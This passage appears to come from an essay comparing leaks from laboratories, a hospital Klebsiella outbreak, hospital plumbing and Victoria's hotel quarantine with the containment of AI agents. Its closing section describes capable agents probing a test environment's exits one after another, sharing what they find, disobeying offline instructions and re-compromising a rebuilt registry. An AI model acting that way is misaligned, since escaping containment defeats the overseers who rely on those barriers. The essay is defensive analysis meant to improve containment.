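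The scientist's check failed because it ended too soon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that some bacteria survive a treatment, and that survivors produce visible growth within a day in 30% of cases and within a week in 95%. If nothing has grown after a day, the chance of survivors is still about 7%. After a week without growth, it is about 0.6%. OpenAI's testers would have made the same mistake with Astra if they had stopped its browser test after a day.

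Moving something to a lower class removes precautions that might have contained the mistake. If the scientist had wrongly treated dead bacteria as live, the mistake would only have wasted some time in a Level 3 laboratory.

### An outbreak among isolated patients

In June 2011 the Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, admitted a 43-year-old woman who carried *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium common in hospital infections. Her strain resisted nearly every antibiotic, and the staff knew this when she arrived. Thompson's *Tracking infectious outbreaks by their genomes* describes how they isolated her, limited contact with her and wore gloves and gowns. She spent two separate days in intensive care, recovered, and went home in July.

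Three weeks later another patient fell ill with the bacterium, and new cases then appeared about once a week. The outbreak reached 18 patients, including the woman. Six died of the infection, and five more died of other illnesses while they had it.

The hospital had correctly classified its first patient and promptly isolated her, but the bacterium still got out. The usual laboratory test couldn't show how, because about 70% of American *Klebsiella* strains produce the same result. Snitkin, Zelazny and colleagues (2012), in *Tracking a Hospital Outbreak of Carbapenem-Resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae with Whole-Genome Sequencing*, instead read the bacterium's whole genome, about six million letters long, in samples from every patient.

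The first patient had carried the bacterium long enough for it to change slightly in different parts of her body. Babiker (2021), in *mSphere of Influence*, explains that seven samples from her varied at only seven positions in its genome, but these differences were enough to sort the other patients into three groups. She had transmitted the bacterium three separate times. One patient caught it from her, probably in intensive care, and passed it to the man who fell ill first.

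Some links remained unclear. Patient 4's bacteria came from the first patient, but the two had never been in contact. According to National Geographic's *Genome detectives unravel spread of stealthy bacteria in a hospital*, five other patients had overlapped with both at different times and could have carried the bacteria from one to the other. None of the five had tested positive, but they may have carried too little of the bacterium for the test to detect.

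As cases mounted, the hospital built a wall to create a separate intensive care unit, barred the unit's doctors, nurses and janitors from working anywhere else, and paid monitors to make sure they followed the rules. MPR News' *Govt. gene sleuths stop superbug that killed 6* (2012) reports that in November staff still found the strain in two patients who had never been in the unit. The hospital then tested all of its 200-odd patients, including those with no symptoms. There were no new cases by the end of the year.

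### Bacteria in the plumbing

During the outbreak, investigators found the strain in six sink drains and on a ventilator that staff had already cleaned. The ventilator probably infected at least one patient. The drains are harder to interpret, because bacteria from a patient could have washed into a sink without coming back out.

Weingarten, Johnson and colleagues, in *Genomic Analysis of Hospital Plumbing Reveals Diverse Reservoir of Bacterial Plasmids*, tested the same hospital from 2012 to 2016 for bacteria that can destroy carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics. The bacteria were in 1.4% of samples from handrails, keyboards and other frequently touched surfaces, 3.2% of those from sinks, 12.5% from housekeeping closets and 79% from waste water and sludge. All seven waste water samples from the intensive care pipes contained them, although hardly any patients carried them. Two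 samples from another floor contained none, but with so few samples, up to 78% of that floor's waste water could have been contaminated.

The researchers also concluded that two patients who stayed in the same room months apart had probably both contributed to a single strain in its sink. The first left in February 2011, and the second arrived that November with a different resistant bacterium. In January 2012 the sink contained a close relative of the first patient's bacterium. It had picked up a resistance gene from the second patient's bacterium on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other.

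Cleaning didn't always work. In another room, a bacterium closely related to one carried by a former patient was still in a drain a year later, after staff had removed pipes and scrubbed with wire brushes and bleach.

Even so, very few of the bacteria in the pipes seem to have reached patients. Only one patient's bacteria closely matched any from the intensive care or manhole waste water. The researchers attributed this to physical separation, proper cleaning and quick responses to new cases.

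In 2016 a mop bucket may have carried a rare resistant bacterium, *Leclercia*, from the hospital's housekeeping closets to a patient. The hospital found the bacterium in one closet's floor drain in June and in other closets by August. In September it turned up in a stem cell transplant patient. Staff used the same mop buckets in the closets and in patient areas, and didn't assign them to particular floors. One of seven buckets carried a strain very like the patient's. Weingarten and colleagues concluded that the patient had probably caught it from the hospital environment, though the genetic evidence couldn't establish which way it had spread. The hospital had three months' warning, but a closet drain was easy to overlook.

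### Hotel quarantine in Victoria

Quarantine in the Australian state of Victoria also leaked through people who worked on both sides of the barrier. From late March 2020, the state held travellers returning from overseas in hotels for two weeks to stop them spreading COVID-19. In May and June the virus passed from guests to staff at two of the hotels, and from the staff to their families and the public. Genetic sequencing later linked almost all of Victoria's deadly second wave to these two outbreaks.

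Subcontractors had hired many of the security guards as casual workers, and some had other jobs. The public inquiry into the programme, led by the former judge Jennifer Coate, recommended that quarantine staff not work at other sites if possible. The NIH hospital had imposed a similar rule on its separate unit, and Pirbright had one requiring people who had worked with the virus to stay away from farms and zoos for a time.

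Two government departments disagreed at the inquiry about who had been in charge. The health department was formally responsible for the emergency but saw the programme as a shared operation. The jobs department had signed the contracts with the security companies and thought it was only supporting the health department. Coate couldn't identify anyone who had decided to use private guards. Without an identifiable decision-maker, nobody had the job of checking whether the decision was a good one, and the guards went to work without adequate training in infection control.

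### Who was responsible, and who noticed

| Case | What was shared | Who was responsible for it | How people noticed the leak | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirbright, 2007 | Drains and a treatment plant | The institute ran the plant, but nobody paid for new pipes | Cattle on a farm fell ill | Unknown, because nobody established when the virus escaped |
| CDC, 2014 | Extracts that moved between laboratories | The CDC | Somebody saw growth in an old sample | A week after the extracts left Level 3 |
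| NIH hospital, 2011 | Intensive care, a ventilator and possibly sinks | The hospital | Another patient fell ill | Three weeks after the first patient went home |
| Victoria, 2020 | Hotels, and staff with lives outside them | Two departments that disagreed | Hotel staff fell ill | About two months after the programme began |

In three of the four cases, the first sign of a leak was a new victim. At the CDC, the first sign was a sample that somebody happened to re-examine. None of these institutions had an alarm to detect a leak through the route that failed, although Pirbright monitored its air carefully.

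Having a single owner didn't prevent the leaks at the CDC or the NIH hospital, but it probably made them easier to deal with. The hospital could decide on its own to build a wall, tear out sinks and test every patient, whereas three organisations at Pirbright had spent years discussing a pipe.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The misunderstanding at Pirbright resembles the one between Anthropic and Irregular, whose test environments had internet access that Anthropic thought they lacked. In both cases, one organisation relied on a barrier without knowing what the other was sending through it or had connected to it. Spratt's remedy would also suit AI developers. A developer that wants a test to run offline can itself block the connection and check that the block works, as well as asking the supplier to do so.

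Genetic tracing also has a counterpart in access credentials. Investigators at the NIH hospital used tiny differences between samples to reconstruct the outbreak, but the two stocks at Pirbright were too alike to tell apart. Jobs that share one login, as OpenAI's did, are equally hard to distinguish. Giving every job, vendor and customer separate credentials takes little effort and would let investigators trace a leak to its source.

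The comparison stops holding when the restricted thing can plan. A virus escapes from a laboratory by accident, but a capable AI agent may look for a way out, testing one possible exit after another and telling other agents what it finds.

Suppose a test environment has 20 possible exits. Nineteen of them each have a 0.1% chance of being open, and one neglected exit has a 20% chance. A microbe that drifts to one exit at random gets out about 1.1% of the time, while an agent that tries all 20 gets out about 21.5% of the time. Making the neglected exit as secure as the others would cut the agent's chance to about 2%. The average security of the exits is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk from a microbe, but the risk from an agent depends mostly on the least secure exit.

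Bacteria can get past a barrier without planning, because the ones that survive an antibiotic multiply. Weingarten and colleagues found that bacteria from patients resisted several drugs more often than bacteria from the building did, possibly because the patients had been taking those drugs. Training can have a similar effect on a model if it rewards completing tasks that require getting around an obstacle.

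AI developers also have some advantages over hospitals. Unlike a virus, a model can follow instructions, so developers can tell it to stay off the internet, although it may not obey. They can also delete a contaminated server and rebuild it from a clean copy, which the NIH hospital could not do with its drains. However, OpenAI's rebuilt registry was compromised again within two weeks, so developers have to leave anything earlier agents stored out of the copy and fix the flaws those agents used.

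Software leaks also leave better records than leaks from drains. In August 2026 Anthropic found a break-in from January by searching old transcripts, while Spratt's group could not check what had gone through the pipes in July 2007. But deleting an escaped model's files from one machine leaves copies elsewhere intact, and a stolen exploit doesn't break down over time as a virus in soil does.
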